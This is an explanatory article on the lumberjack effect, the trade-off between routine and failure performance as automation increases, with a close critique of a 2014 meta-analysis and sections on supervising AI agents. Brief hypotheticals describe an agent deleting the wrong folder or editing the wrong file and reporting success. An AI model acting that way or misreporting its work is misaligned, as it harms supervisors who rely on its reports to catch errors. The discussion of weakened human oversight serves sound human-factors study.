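# The lumberjack effect in automation and the supervision of AI agents

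## What is the lumberjack effect?

The lumberjack effect is the claim that when a machine takes over more of a task, the person and machine perform better together while the machine works but worse when it fails. The claim comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) used the phrase "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" to liken working automation to a standing tree and failed automation to a falling one, in a talk for NASA titled *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*.

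In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) give the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A version that does more of the work should make the surgeon faster and more accurate, with less effort, while it works. If it fails or makes an error, that surgeon should perform worse than a colleague whose software did less. The lumberjack effect is the claim that these outcomes are linked, so that the systems that help most when they work also do the most harm when they fail.

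"Failure" has a broad meaning here. Wickens includes software bugs and a calculator whose battery dies, but also machines that behave in ways their users did not expect, as in the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max. In one kind of failure, a loss of service, the automation stops and the person can see that it has, as when a hospital pump shuts off. In another kind, a wrong action, the automation keeps working but does the wrong thing, as when the pump runs smoothly at ten times the correct dose. Failure performance is how well the person and machine do in either case, while routine performance is how well they do when the automation works properly. Many experiments measure the narrower return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does the task after the automation has stopped and the person must take over.

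### Stages, levels and degree

To test the claim, researchers need to define "more automation". They usually start from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* sorts automation into four stages, according to which part of the mental and physical work it does. The example of a hospital patient can illustrate these stages.

The first stage is acquiring information. A bedside monitor tracks the patient's pulse and temperature and sounds an alert when the readings look abnormal. The second stage is analysing information, as when software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis such as a blood infection. The third stage is choosing an action. The software recommends a treatment, such as an antibiotic at a particular dose. The last stage is carrying out the action, which an infusion pump does by delivering the drug into a vein.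 A hospital can automate these stages to different degrees. For example, software might make the diagnosis and leave the treatment to a doctor, or choose the drug after a doctor makes the diagnosis. Late-stage automation is automation that chooses actions, carries them out, or both.

The level of automation is how much of the work the machine does within a stage, from a little to nearly all of it. The idea goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated vehicles with robot arms. Its levels describe how a person and a computer can divide a decision. Low on the scale, the computer offers a selection of options and the person picks one. Higher up, the computer picks an option and may carry it out unless the person vetoes it. At the top, it decides alone. In the hospital, software low on the scale would list four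 suitable antibiotics, software higher up would order one unless the doctor objected within a few minutes, and software at the top would order one without asking.

Wickens illustrates stages and levels with a device that helps pilots avoid collisions. In the assessment stage, a low-level version displays all nearby aircraft, while a high-level version displays only the one most likely to be a threat. In the decision stage, a low-level version offers the choice "climb or turn left", while a high-level version tells the pilot to climb, and sometimes flies the maneuver itself.

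Degree of automation combines the two dimensions, level and stage, into a single ranking. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it has a higher level or automates a later stage. A system with higher levels at more stages therefore ranks above one with lower levels at fewer stages. The ranking doesn't measure how much more automated one system is than another.

Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. Suppose one collision aid shows the pilot only the most threatening aircraft and leaves the manoeuvre entirely to the pilot, while another shows all the traffic but adds "climb or turn left". The first has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage, and the second has a lower level at a later stage. Deciding which is more automated would require knowing how many steps of assessment equal one step of decision. Researchers have no such conversion, and some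 doubt that there could be one. This has done little harm so far because experimenters have mostly compared systems that the rules can rank. It matters more for anyone placing a new product on the scale, since real products mix levels and stages freely.

### The predicted curves

If one lines up systems from the lowest degree to the highest, the lumberjack effect predicts the course of four quantities.

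Routine performance should rise, and workload, the effort the task demands of the person, should fall. The drop in workload is almost true by definition, because a machine that does more leaves less for the person to do. The exception is automation that adds tasks of its own, such as setting it up and monitoring it.

Situation awareness should fall too. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described three levels of it: knowing the current state of the task and the machine, understanding that state, and predicting what comes next. A nurse beside an infusion pump has the first if she knows the current flow rate, the second if she understands that the rate is too high for this patient, and the third if she can predict what will happen to the patient's blood pressure in the next 15 minutes. A person can lose awareness of the task or of the machine separately. A pilot may lose track of the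 aircraft's altitude, or may know the altitude but be wrong about which mode the autopilot is in. Wickens places the loss at Endsley's first two levels: with more automation, people look less at the process the machine is running and understand less of what the machine is doing.

The fourth quantity, failure performance, should also fall, and this drop is what the falling tree stands for. Wickens expects it to be steepest the first time the automation fails, because the person has had no reason to expect a failure. The third and fourth curves should be connected. A person with less to do turns to other work, which is often the reason for buying the machine, and so knows less about the automated task when it goes wrong.

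A higher degree of automation can still be the better choice, even though it makes performance worse when the automation fails. If *p* is the chance of failure on a given run, average performance is (1 − *p*) times routine performance plus *p* times failure performance. Increasing the degree of automation improves routine performance and worsens failure performance, so it raises the average as long as (1 − *p*) times the gain is larger than *p* times the loss. With one failure in a thousand runs, the loss would have to be 999 times the gain to cancel the benefit. The loss will never be that large for a slow spreadsheet, but it easily can be for an aircraft, where the gain may be a little less effort in the cockpit and the loss may be a crash.

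The shape of the curves matters as well as their direction. If performance during automation failures stayed level up to a fairly high degree of automation and only then dropped, a designer could automate up to that point without making performance during failures worse. If it declined from the start, every gain in routine performance from more automation would come with worse performance when the automation failed.

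### From Bainbridge to the lumberjack

The worry is much older than the name. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

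Taking over from automation requires skills that operators no longer practise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that because manual skill fades without use, an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may have become a beginner again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators have to step in, so she argued that they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

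The operator also lacks current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over quickly from an automatic system has not had that time and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for people to monitor automation. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. Speed and complexity also make monitoring difficult. If the computer is there because it decides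 faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if the computer was brought in because human judgement was inadequate.

Bainbridge's final irony is the closest to the later idea of the lumberjack effect. She argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

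Her argument gave reasons to expect trouble from automation, but it did not compare different degrees of it. Most experiments of the 1970s and early 1980s did not either, since they compared automation with no automation. From about 1990, a modest number of laboratories began to test two or more degrees on the same task. Some experiments found the trade-off, some did not, and in others a middle degree seemed the best compromise. Wickens and his co-workers then pooled the experiments and named the long-suspected trade-off the lumberjack effect. They report that a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the predicted pattern, but concede that it included few studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

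### The agent and its supervisor

AI agents are a newer kind of automation that covers all four stages at once. An agent is a system built on a language model, a program that generates text, and it pursues a goal by choosing actions and executing them through tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's software agent, Codex, does this. A person types a request, and the model produces either a message or a tool call, which is an instruction to do something such as run a command or change a file. The surrounding program executes the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the person, which returns control to them.

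One request can set off many rounds of this. OpenAI counts them all as a single turn of the conversation, and notes that the main output is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine, while the closing message only signals that the work is finished. An agent asked to fix a crashing program reads the error log (acquisition), works out the cause (analysis), selects a fix (choice) and edits the code (execution). By the three rules, it has a much higher degree of automation than an assistant that explains the error and leaves the fix to the programmer. If the lumberjack effect carries over to such systems, which differ in several ways from autopilots and plant controllers, the agent should help more than the assistant when it works correctly and lead to a worse outcome when it fails.

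The supervisor, usually not a control-room specialist, is the person who sets an agent's task and is responsible for noticing and fixing its errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress that this person must pursue their own goal with the agent while also approving its actions, judging whether its steps are accurate and safe, and anticipating their consequences. They apply Bainbridge's irony directly to agents and argue that long use of agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their work is a position paper that relies on other people's studies.

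Supervisors' tasks vary widely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring the work in progress, stepping in, inspecting the finished product, and investigating incidents. Each task gives the supervisor different information and a different amount of time. Someone who approves a plan to "delete the old backups" can't catch the error if the agent passes the wrong folder to the delete command forty steps later.

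## What did the 2014 meta-analysis find, and how firm is it?

The statistical evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mostly from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, which pooled the results of earlier experiments. Most of those experiments were too small to settle much alone, but the team concluded that the pooled data "fairly conclusively confirm" the effect. The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is strong, while the evidence that it worsens performance after a failure is much weaker. The best-known refinement of the finding, a critical boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses actions, is based on only two experiments.

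### Which experiments went in

Onnasch and her co-authors searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They included the eighteen experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant outcome. Participants directed air traffic, routed uncrewed aircraft, operated robot arms, handled icing in flight or looked after a simulated spacecraft cabin.

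The requirement of "at least one relevant outcome" is loose. In their 2020 reply to critics, Wickens and colleagues recalled a stricter rule, under which an experiment had to measure performance on the automated task and also either performance when the automation failed or situation awareness. In the published table, five of the 18 experiments have neither failure performance nor situation awareness: Crocoll and Coury (1990), Sarter and Schroeder (2001), Wright and Kaber (2005), Rovira and colleagues (2007) and Röttger and colleagues (2009). These five can help to show that automation is useful while it works, but they provide no evidence on whether it worsens failure performance or situation awareness.

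### From results to ranks

Most meta-analyses average effect sizes, which measure how large each difference was. Few of the 18 experiments had reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team used ranks instead. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, following the rules about stages and levels, and gave rank 0 to any condition without automation. One team member did the ranking and two others checked it. The rules could rank the systems compared in every experiment.

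They then ranked the same conditions by how well people did. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank; otherwise they tied. (By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.) The team grouped outcomes into broad categories such as "routine performance", which included the time needed to identify a fault, the accuracy of a decision, and how long a reading stayed outside its target range. If an experiment had several measures of the same outcome, the team merged them into one ranking.

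The next step was to see how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It compares the conditions two at a time. A pair agrees if the more automated condition also has the better result, and disagrees if it has the worse one. With ties allowed,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on result).

Tau is +1 if the results rise at every step up in automation, and −1 if they fall at every step.

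Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with high than with low or medium, which don't differ. The performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Of the three pairs, low–high and medium–high have the same order on automation and performance, while low–medium ties on performance. No pairs tie on automation, so tau = 2/√(3 × 2) = .816. If people had instead done significantly worse with high than with the other two, tau would have been −.816.

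A tau obtained this way doesn't measure the size of a difference. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference produces +1 or −1, whether people were a little slower or could hardly do the task. A difference that misses significance counts as zero, even if it is real and the experiment had too few participants to detect it. The team acknowledged that this coarse coding might have led them to underestimate some trends. It can also exaggerate them, because a small difference that just reaches significance counts as much as a large one.

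Giving unaided work a rank of 0 causes a different problem. If an experiment compares no automation, a modest aid and a powerful aid, and both aids improve performance equally, the performance ranks are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. Two pairs agree and one ties, so tau is again .816. A high tau can therefore come from having any automation at all, whereas the meta-analysis was supposed to compare degrees of automation.

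This happened in at least one of the 18. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students deal with faults in a simulated life-support system, either unaided or with one of three aids of increasing degree. Near the end of the automated part, the aid misdiagnosed a fault. Between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three groups. Only one of the 14 unaided students got that fault wrong. In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a tau of −.707 for situation awareness, which is exactly what the formula gives, −3/√(6 × 3), if the unaided group comes first and the three aided groups tie. That value counts as evidence that awareness falls as automation increases, although errors in the experiment rose when students had any aid and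 did not rise significantly further with the more automated ones.

### What counted as a failure

Onnasch's team measured failure performance only as return-to-manual performance after a complete breakdown, which is a loss of service. When a person followed bad advice from automation that was still running, the team recorded the mistake under situation awareness, reasoning that the person had not realised the automation was wrong. The same category included direct tests of awareness, in which experimenters ask people about the current state of the system, along with questionnaires, mode errors and failures to respond when the automation raised no alarm.

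The reasoning is sensible, since people who follow bad advice often don't know that it is bad, but some people notice a conflict between the advice and the instruments and trust the advice anyway. Because the meta-analysis pools the two kinds of evidence, none of its numbers isolates what happens when automation takes a wrong action. The return-to-manual result is about a different event from an AI agent editing the wrong file and reporting success. The situation-awareness result is closer to that case, but it mixes errors of this kind with answers to questions about altitudes and tank levels.

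### The averages

For each outcome, the team averaged the taus across experiments, weighting each experiment equally. They used a one-tailed t test to check whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted. The table shows the averages, the team's published p-values, and the number of experiments in which the outcome rose, stayed level or fell as automation increased.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Up / level / down | Printed p |
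|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 / 3 / 1 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 2 / 2 / 5 | .031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 2 / 4 / 6 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 / 4 / 5 | .049 |

The finding that more automation improves routine performance is solid and unsurprising. As the team pointed out, automation that didn't improve performance or reduce effort would seldom be deployed. Only Calhoun and colleagues (2009), in an experiment on routing uncrewed aircraft, found the opposite (tau = −.816). Eight experiments also measured performance on a second task done alongside the automated one. Three found that people did better on it with more automation, and five found no difference.

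The return-to-manual result is less secure. Five experiments found worse recovery with more automation: Endsley and Kiris (1995), Kaber and colleagues (2000), one of two reports by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), and the two from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. Tau was zero in Kaber and Endsley (2004) and Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), and close to zero (+.025) in Endsley and Kaber (1999). It was +.333 in the second Lorenz report, which Onnasch and her co-authors leave out when their text mentions five experiments with negative results and three without. Manzey and colleagues also describe a Lorenz group experiment in which people with the most automated aid recovered better than those with a less automated one, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. They had time to check because that aid waited a fixed period for a veto before it acted. Manzey and colleagues thought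 this difference between the aids, along with strong practice effects, made the result hard to interpret.

The p-value of .031 also depends on the one-tailed test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that more automation might help people recover. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to about .06. The one-tailed test is defensible because theory predicted the direction in advance, but earlier experiments had already found exceptions, so a result in the other direction was conceivable.

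The most direct evidence for a trade-off comes from experiments that measured both routine performance and recovery. There are eight in the table, though the text gives nine. In seven of the eight, the tau for routine performance is higher than the tau for recovery, and in the other, Metzger and Parasuraman, both are zero. The team treated this as support for the trade-off. But recovery can have the lower tau and still improve with more automation. In the second Lorenz report, more automation went with better performance before the breakdown (+.816) and, less reliably, after it (+.333). Four of the eight show a full trade-off, in which more automation went with better routine performance and worse recovery: Kaber and colleagues, the first Lorenz report and the two Berlin experiments.

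The remaining two averages, for workload and situation awareness, are weaker still. Lower workload with more automation should be the easiest prediction to confirm, yet people reported *more* workload with more automation in Endsley and Kaber (+.80) and in Wright and Kaber (+.91). The printed p-value for workload also looks like a mistake. With 12 experiments, the reported t statistic of −1.284 corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, not .056. For situation awareness, the t statistic is −1.809, and significance at the 5% level with 11 experiments requires −1.812, so that average is borderline. The experiments by Endsley and Kaber (+.60) and Kaber and Endsley (+.26) found better awareness with more automation.

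Onnasch and her co-authors were cautious about situation awareness because they had so little data on it. They still suggested that losing awareness is what makes recovery harder, and said that the two experiments with the largest trade-off, Kaber and colleagues and Manzey and colleagues, also had large losses of awareness. In their table, however, the largest trade-off is in the other Berlin experiment, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), with +1 for routine performance, −1 for recovery and a tau of zero for situation awareness. The loss of awareness in Manzey and colleagues is the −.707 that came from comparing aided with unaided students. Awareness and recovery may well be linked, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

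### The critical boundary

The most influential part of the meta-analysis is a follow-up calculation. Onnasch and her co-authors suspected that the step from analysing information (stage two) to choosing an action (stage three) might matter more than other increases in automation. They selected six experiments that had varied automation across that step: Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, Cummings and Mitchell (2007), Rovira and colleagues, Reichenbach and colleagues, and Manzey and colleagues. For these six, they reported an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 in the full set.

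The jump from −.34 to −.90 is striking, and it led the researchers to recommend that people keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out when recovery from a breakdown matters. This sharpened the older, vaguer advice that a medium level of automation is best. They explained the jump by suggesting that people remember and understand more when they come up with an action themselves, but that mechanism needs its own evidence.

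Four of the six experiments have no return-to-manual result in the table. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, reprints the rows for Cummings and Mitchell and for Sarter and Schroeder with those cells blank. The row for Crocoll and Coury has only a routine result. The row for Rovira and colleagues has three values, and the published averages come out right only if those values are for routine performance, the second task and workload. The other two results are −.816 for Manzey and colleagues and −1 for Reichenbach and colleagues. Their average is −.908, so the reported −.90 must be the average of two experiments, not six.

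Both experiments come from the same Berlin laboratory and the same three researchers, two of whom, Onnasch and Manzey, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Both used the same simulated life-support system, with 56 engineering students in one and 32 in the other. None of this makes the results wrong, but two experiments on one task can't show that a boundary holds across aviation, process control and other automated work.

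The two experiments also don't place the loss in unaided performance at the supposed boundary. Manzey and colleagues tested one aid that diagnosed the fault, a second that also recommended what to do, and a third that also carried out the recommendation once the student agreed. When the students went back to working without help, the three groups didn't differ in how accurately or quickly they identified faults. They differed only in how well they kept the oxygen level in range. Students who had used either of the first two aids had improved at this since the start, while those who had used the third had become slightly worse. The researchers tested this difference by combining the first two groups and comparing them with the third, and they described the result as "some, albeit weak" evidence. So performance suffered when the aid began carrying out actions, and having it choose them made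 no detectable difference. The tau of −.816 reflects this pattern, since three conditions produce that value if the lower two tie and the highest does worse.

Reichenbach and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because they compared only an aid that diagnosed with one that did everything. They didn't test an aid that recommends an action and leaves the person to carry it out. If recovery was worse with the more automated aid, automating either the choice or the action could be responsible. The problem with recovery also appeared mainly in a night session, after the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. With only two conditions, a result like that becomes a tau of −1, the strongest possible value.

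Much of the overall finding about recovery also depends on the two Berlin experiments. Removing them leaves seven return-to-manual experiments and shrinks the average from −.34 to −.17. The t statistic shrinks to −1.21, with a one-tailed p of about .14, so the result is no longer close to significant.

The boundary between giving information and recommending an action may still matter. Manzey and colleagues summarise two experiments from other groups that compared the two. Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid that either identified the kind of icing on the aircraft or also recommended a response. Wrong information from either aid made the pilots perform worse, but more so when it came with a recommendation. Rovira and colleagues found something similar in a simulated military task, where bad advice hurt decisions most when the aid recommended one best option. By the meta-analysis's own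 rule, following bad advice should count as lost situation awareness, yet its table has no value for this in either experiment. The averages therefore leave out the evidence that best fits the boundary. That evidence also concerns wrong actions rather than the breakdowns that the −.90 describes. The findings conflict as well, since students in Manzey and colleagues' study accepted a wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three aids.

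### Students, small numbers and no effect sizes

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. One of the other four used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. Of the remaining three, only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery, and it has a tau of zero for every outcome. Onnasch and her co-authors reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but they were unlikely to detect a difference with only one experiment to go on. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the pooled results might hold for simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but gave designers no basis for predictions about complex workplaces. They also doubted that the ranking method could support any conclusions about degree of automation. Researchers have since disputed whether trained professionals show the effect.

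The team also tested whether the effect depended on how long people had practised, how many tasks they had to do at once, or how clearly the display showed what the automation was doing. They found no evidence that it did. They were reluctant to conclude that clear displays don't help, because they had too little data to detect a benefit. None of the experiments had used training that prepares people for a first failure, so the meta-analysis can't show whether such training would reduce the drop in performance when automation fails.

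The nine return-to-manual experiments are also not fully independent of one another. Endsley, Kaber or both worked on four of them. Raja Parasuraman, one of the researchers behind the four-stage model, co-authored three, and the Berlin group ran the other two, using essentially the same task as the Lorenz group. A t test treats each experiment as independent evidence. Experiments that share a task and a way of measuring can be skewed in the same way, and the test will then make the average look more certain than it is.

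The most practical limitation is the lack of effect sizes. An average tau of −.34 describes how consistently performance worsens as the degree of automation rises, so it doesn't mean that people perform 34% worse. The meta-analysis doesn't report how large the routine gain and the failure loss are, which a designer needs to know to decide whether a higher degree of automation is worth having.

Ranks also can't show the shape of the curve. Onnasch and her co-authors concluded that there is no level up to which designers can automate without drawbacks, and that each step up seems to add some risk. But a flat line followed by a sudden drop, as in the Berlin result of −.816, can produce a negative tau just as a steady decline can. They admitted that they couldn't tell how far the trade-off was linear, which is hard to reconcile with a firm statement about every step.

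### Since 2014

No one appears to have repeated the analysis with more experiments or with effect sizes, although there are meta-analyses on related questions. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of how partial automation affected drivers' workload, where they looked and whether they turned to other activities. These effects might lead to poor recovery, but they are not measures of it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) covers 87 studies and 265 effect sizes, far more than Onnasch's team had, and reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. That supports the link between awareness and performance in the proposed explanation, but leaves open whether more automation reduces awareness.

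Researchers still rely on the 2014 paper. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) cited it as the meta-analysis on the subject, while noting exceptions. They also ran a larger test than either of the Berlin experiments, giving 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close and, if so, move one. For the other half, the automation moved an aircraft automatically. In both groups, the automation missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch. Students with the less automated version resolved these missed conflicts faster.

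This is welcome evidence from a different laboratory and task, with more than twice as many participants as the two Berlin experiments combined. The failures also differed, because the automation stayed on but missed particular conflicts, whereas the students in the earlier experiments lost it altogether. The result supports the general prediction that people are slower to step in when a machine has been doing more. But the more automated version both chose the manoeuvre and carried it out, so the experiment can't separate the effect of handing over the choice from that of handing over the action.

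## Why would people recover worse when the machine chooses the action?

Researchers have offered four main explanations. People may remember and understand less of a decision that a machine made for them. Once they trust the machine, they may turn their attention to other work. They may accept wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. And their skill may fade from lack of use. All four can be true at once, but they concern different failures. A pilot who has lost the skill to fly by hand may notice straight away that the autopilot has stopped and still handle the aircraft badly. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have the skill to correct it but not realize it is wrong.

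### Remembering what you chose yourself

In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf reported that people remember a word better when they produce it themselves, for instance by completing a cue, than when they read it. Onnasch and her co-authors based their explanation of the critical boundary on this "generation effect". Nurses who pick a drug themselves have to think about the patient's condition and what the drug should do, and they still know these things if the software crashes. They can skip that thinking if they only approve the software's pick.

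The best support comes from *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995). Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that works out decisions from stored knowledge, and varied how much control people kept. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions by themselves, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. According to Manzey and colleagues, the loss was greatest in a group whose system proposed a decision and acted on it once the person agreed.

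Endsley and Kiris considered several possible reasons, including lost skill, poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people get from the task. They thought the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people follow decisions instead of working them out. Consistent with this, the participants had no second task to turn to, and the workload they reported did not fall as automation increased. But passivity is an inference, because the experiment varied how much control people had, and having less control could also have made them watch less closely.

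The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues counts against the generation effect. After a day of training, students worked through five 40-minute blocks, the first and last unaided and the middle three with one of the three aids. They found faults faster in the last block than in the first, with no detectable loss of accuracy and no difference between the aids. If people keep their understanding by making decisions themselves, two hours of ready-made diagnoses should have made the students worse at finding faults. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students had maintained and even extended their knowledge of the system while using the aid.

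The two results may be compatible. The students opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, so they kept working through the faults even after the aid had supplied an answer. If checking an answer properly takes much of the same thinking as producing one, then whether people work through the reasons for a choice matters more than who makes it. Neither experiment tested this directly.

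### Attention that moves elsewhere

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Measuring it requires a standard for how much checking is enough, since a person who ignores a machine that never errs isn't being complacent. Manzey and colleagues worked out which checks would confirm or refute each diagnosis. The simplest faults needed two readings, harder ones needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings and two changes to the controls to see how the system responded. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer logs show which readings each student opened.

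As the blocks went by, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this change as efficient rather than complacent, because the students had learned what they could skip. Complacency appeared only with the hardest faults, where students whose aid carried out the repairs completed fewer of the essential checks than the other two groups. Most of them opened the readings but didn't make the control changes those checks required. They were the only students who no longer had to work the controls during a repair, and they seem to have stopped doing so when checking as well.

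The same students were quicker to accept a diagnosis. On average, they sent the correct repair order 20.9 seconds after the alarm, compared with 28.3 seconds for students with the diagnosing aid and 28.5 for those with the recommending aid, even though all three groups received the same diagnoses. They also improved at once on a side task, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute, while the other aided groups improved more slowly. This fits the idea that people move their attention to other work when a machine does more. But the shift came with the aid that carried out actions, and having the aid choose the action made almost no difference to the repair time.

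### Freed attention can go into monitoring

When a machine does more of the work, people have more time to watch it. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) found this in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, using essentially the same life-support task that the Berlin group used later. Their least automated aid was a computerised fault-finding guide. The middle one diagnosed the fault and advised how to recover from it. The most automated one also carried out the recovery, subject to the person's approval or veto. In 10% of the trials the aid failed completely and participants had to find the fault without it.

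The lumberjack effect predicts that people with the most automated aid should have coped worst in those trials, but they slowed down less at identifying faults than people with the middle aid did. The researchers looked at which information participants had sampled while the aids were working, and found that people with the most automated aid, who did not have to carry out the recovery, used the time to assess the fault. People with the middle aid had to carry out its advice by hand, which presumably kept them busy just when they could have learned most about what had gone wrong.

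Lorenz and colleagues concluded that designers don't always have to reduce automation to protect situation awareness. Automating the recovery can improve people's understanding, as long as the display lets them look up information efficiently. These results are a serious problem for the advice to keep people involved in carrying out actions, because the people who still carried them out slowed down more. They are less of a problem for the advice to keep people involved in choosing, since the middle and most automated aids both chose the action.

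Manzey and colleagues doubted this result partly because the aid waited a fixed time for a veto. That wait may also explain why the two experiments came out differently. Similar help led to more checking when the wait was compulsory, since people lost nothing by using the time to check. In the Berlin experiment, the aid acted as soon as the student confirmed, so every extra check delayed the repair, and students with the most automated aid spent the least time checking.

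The experiments also gave people different reasons to stay alert. In the Lorenz experiment, the automation failed in one trial in ten, so participants had plenty of chances to learn that they might have to find a fault alone. The Berlin students saw 18 correct diagnoses in a row, not counting practice, before the first wrong one.

The studies also measured different kinds of recovery. Lorenz and colleagues' surprising result was about how quickly people identified faults, while the weak loss in Berlin was in how well students kept the oxygen level in range. More automation could help people identify faults faster by giving them time to study the faults, but make them worse at keeping the oxygen level in range by taking away their practice at the controls.

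So the attention account predicts that more automation will make people look away when checking is slow, when other work is waiting and when they don't expect a failure, but not necessarily otherwise.

### Accepting wrong advice and missing silent faults

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine hasn't raised an alarm. It matters most when the machine takes a wrong action, since people who don't notice the error never try to recover from it.

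Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment shows how harmful wrong advice can be. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small wing at the back, and a tailplane stall calls for nearly the opposite response to a wing stall. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-authored, describes the design. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice causes. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had it on the tailplane and four had none. Some pilots had no aid, some had a status display showing where the ice was, and some had a command display recommending a response. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

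The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% when an aid gave accurate information, and 89% when the information was wrong. If those rates hold for icing encounters in general, an aid that is right 70% of the time produces stalls in about 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. An aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

Manzey and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to pilots following the aid when the shaking they could feel contradicted it. Besides the extra harm from a wrong recommendation, Sarter and Schroeder found that pilots performed much worse when they were unfamiliar with the kind of icing. They suggested that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that when a pilot has to respond to a stall immediately, a command display may be preferable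 even if it is sometimes wrong.

Rovira and colleagues (2007) tested four aids in their simulated military task, one that provided information and three that helped with the decision to different extents. All four improved performance when they were right. When the advice was wrong, people decided less accurately than they did unaided, and accuracy fell most with the aid that named a single best option.

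These two experiments are the best evidence that it matters whether the machine chooses the action. A likely reason is that a recommendation lets people skip working out a response themselves. A pilot who learns only that there is ice on the tailplane still has to do this, and may realise along the way that the shaking doesn't fit that diagnosis, whereas one who is told what to do doesn't need to think about where the ice is.

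Manzey and colleagues found no such difference, but with groups of 14 they could have detected only a very large one. All the students saw the diagnosis and could take their time checking it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people receive a bad recommendation and have seconds to act.

### Looking without seeing

In the first Berlin experiment, 18 of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had skipped something essential. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

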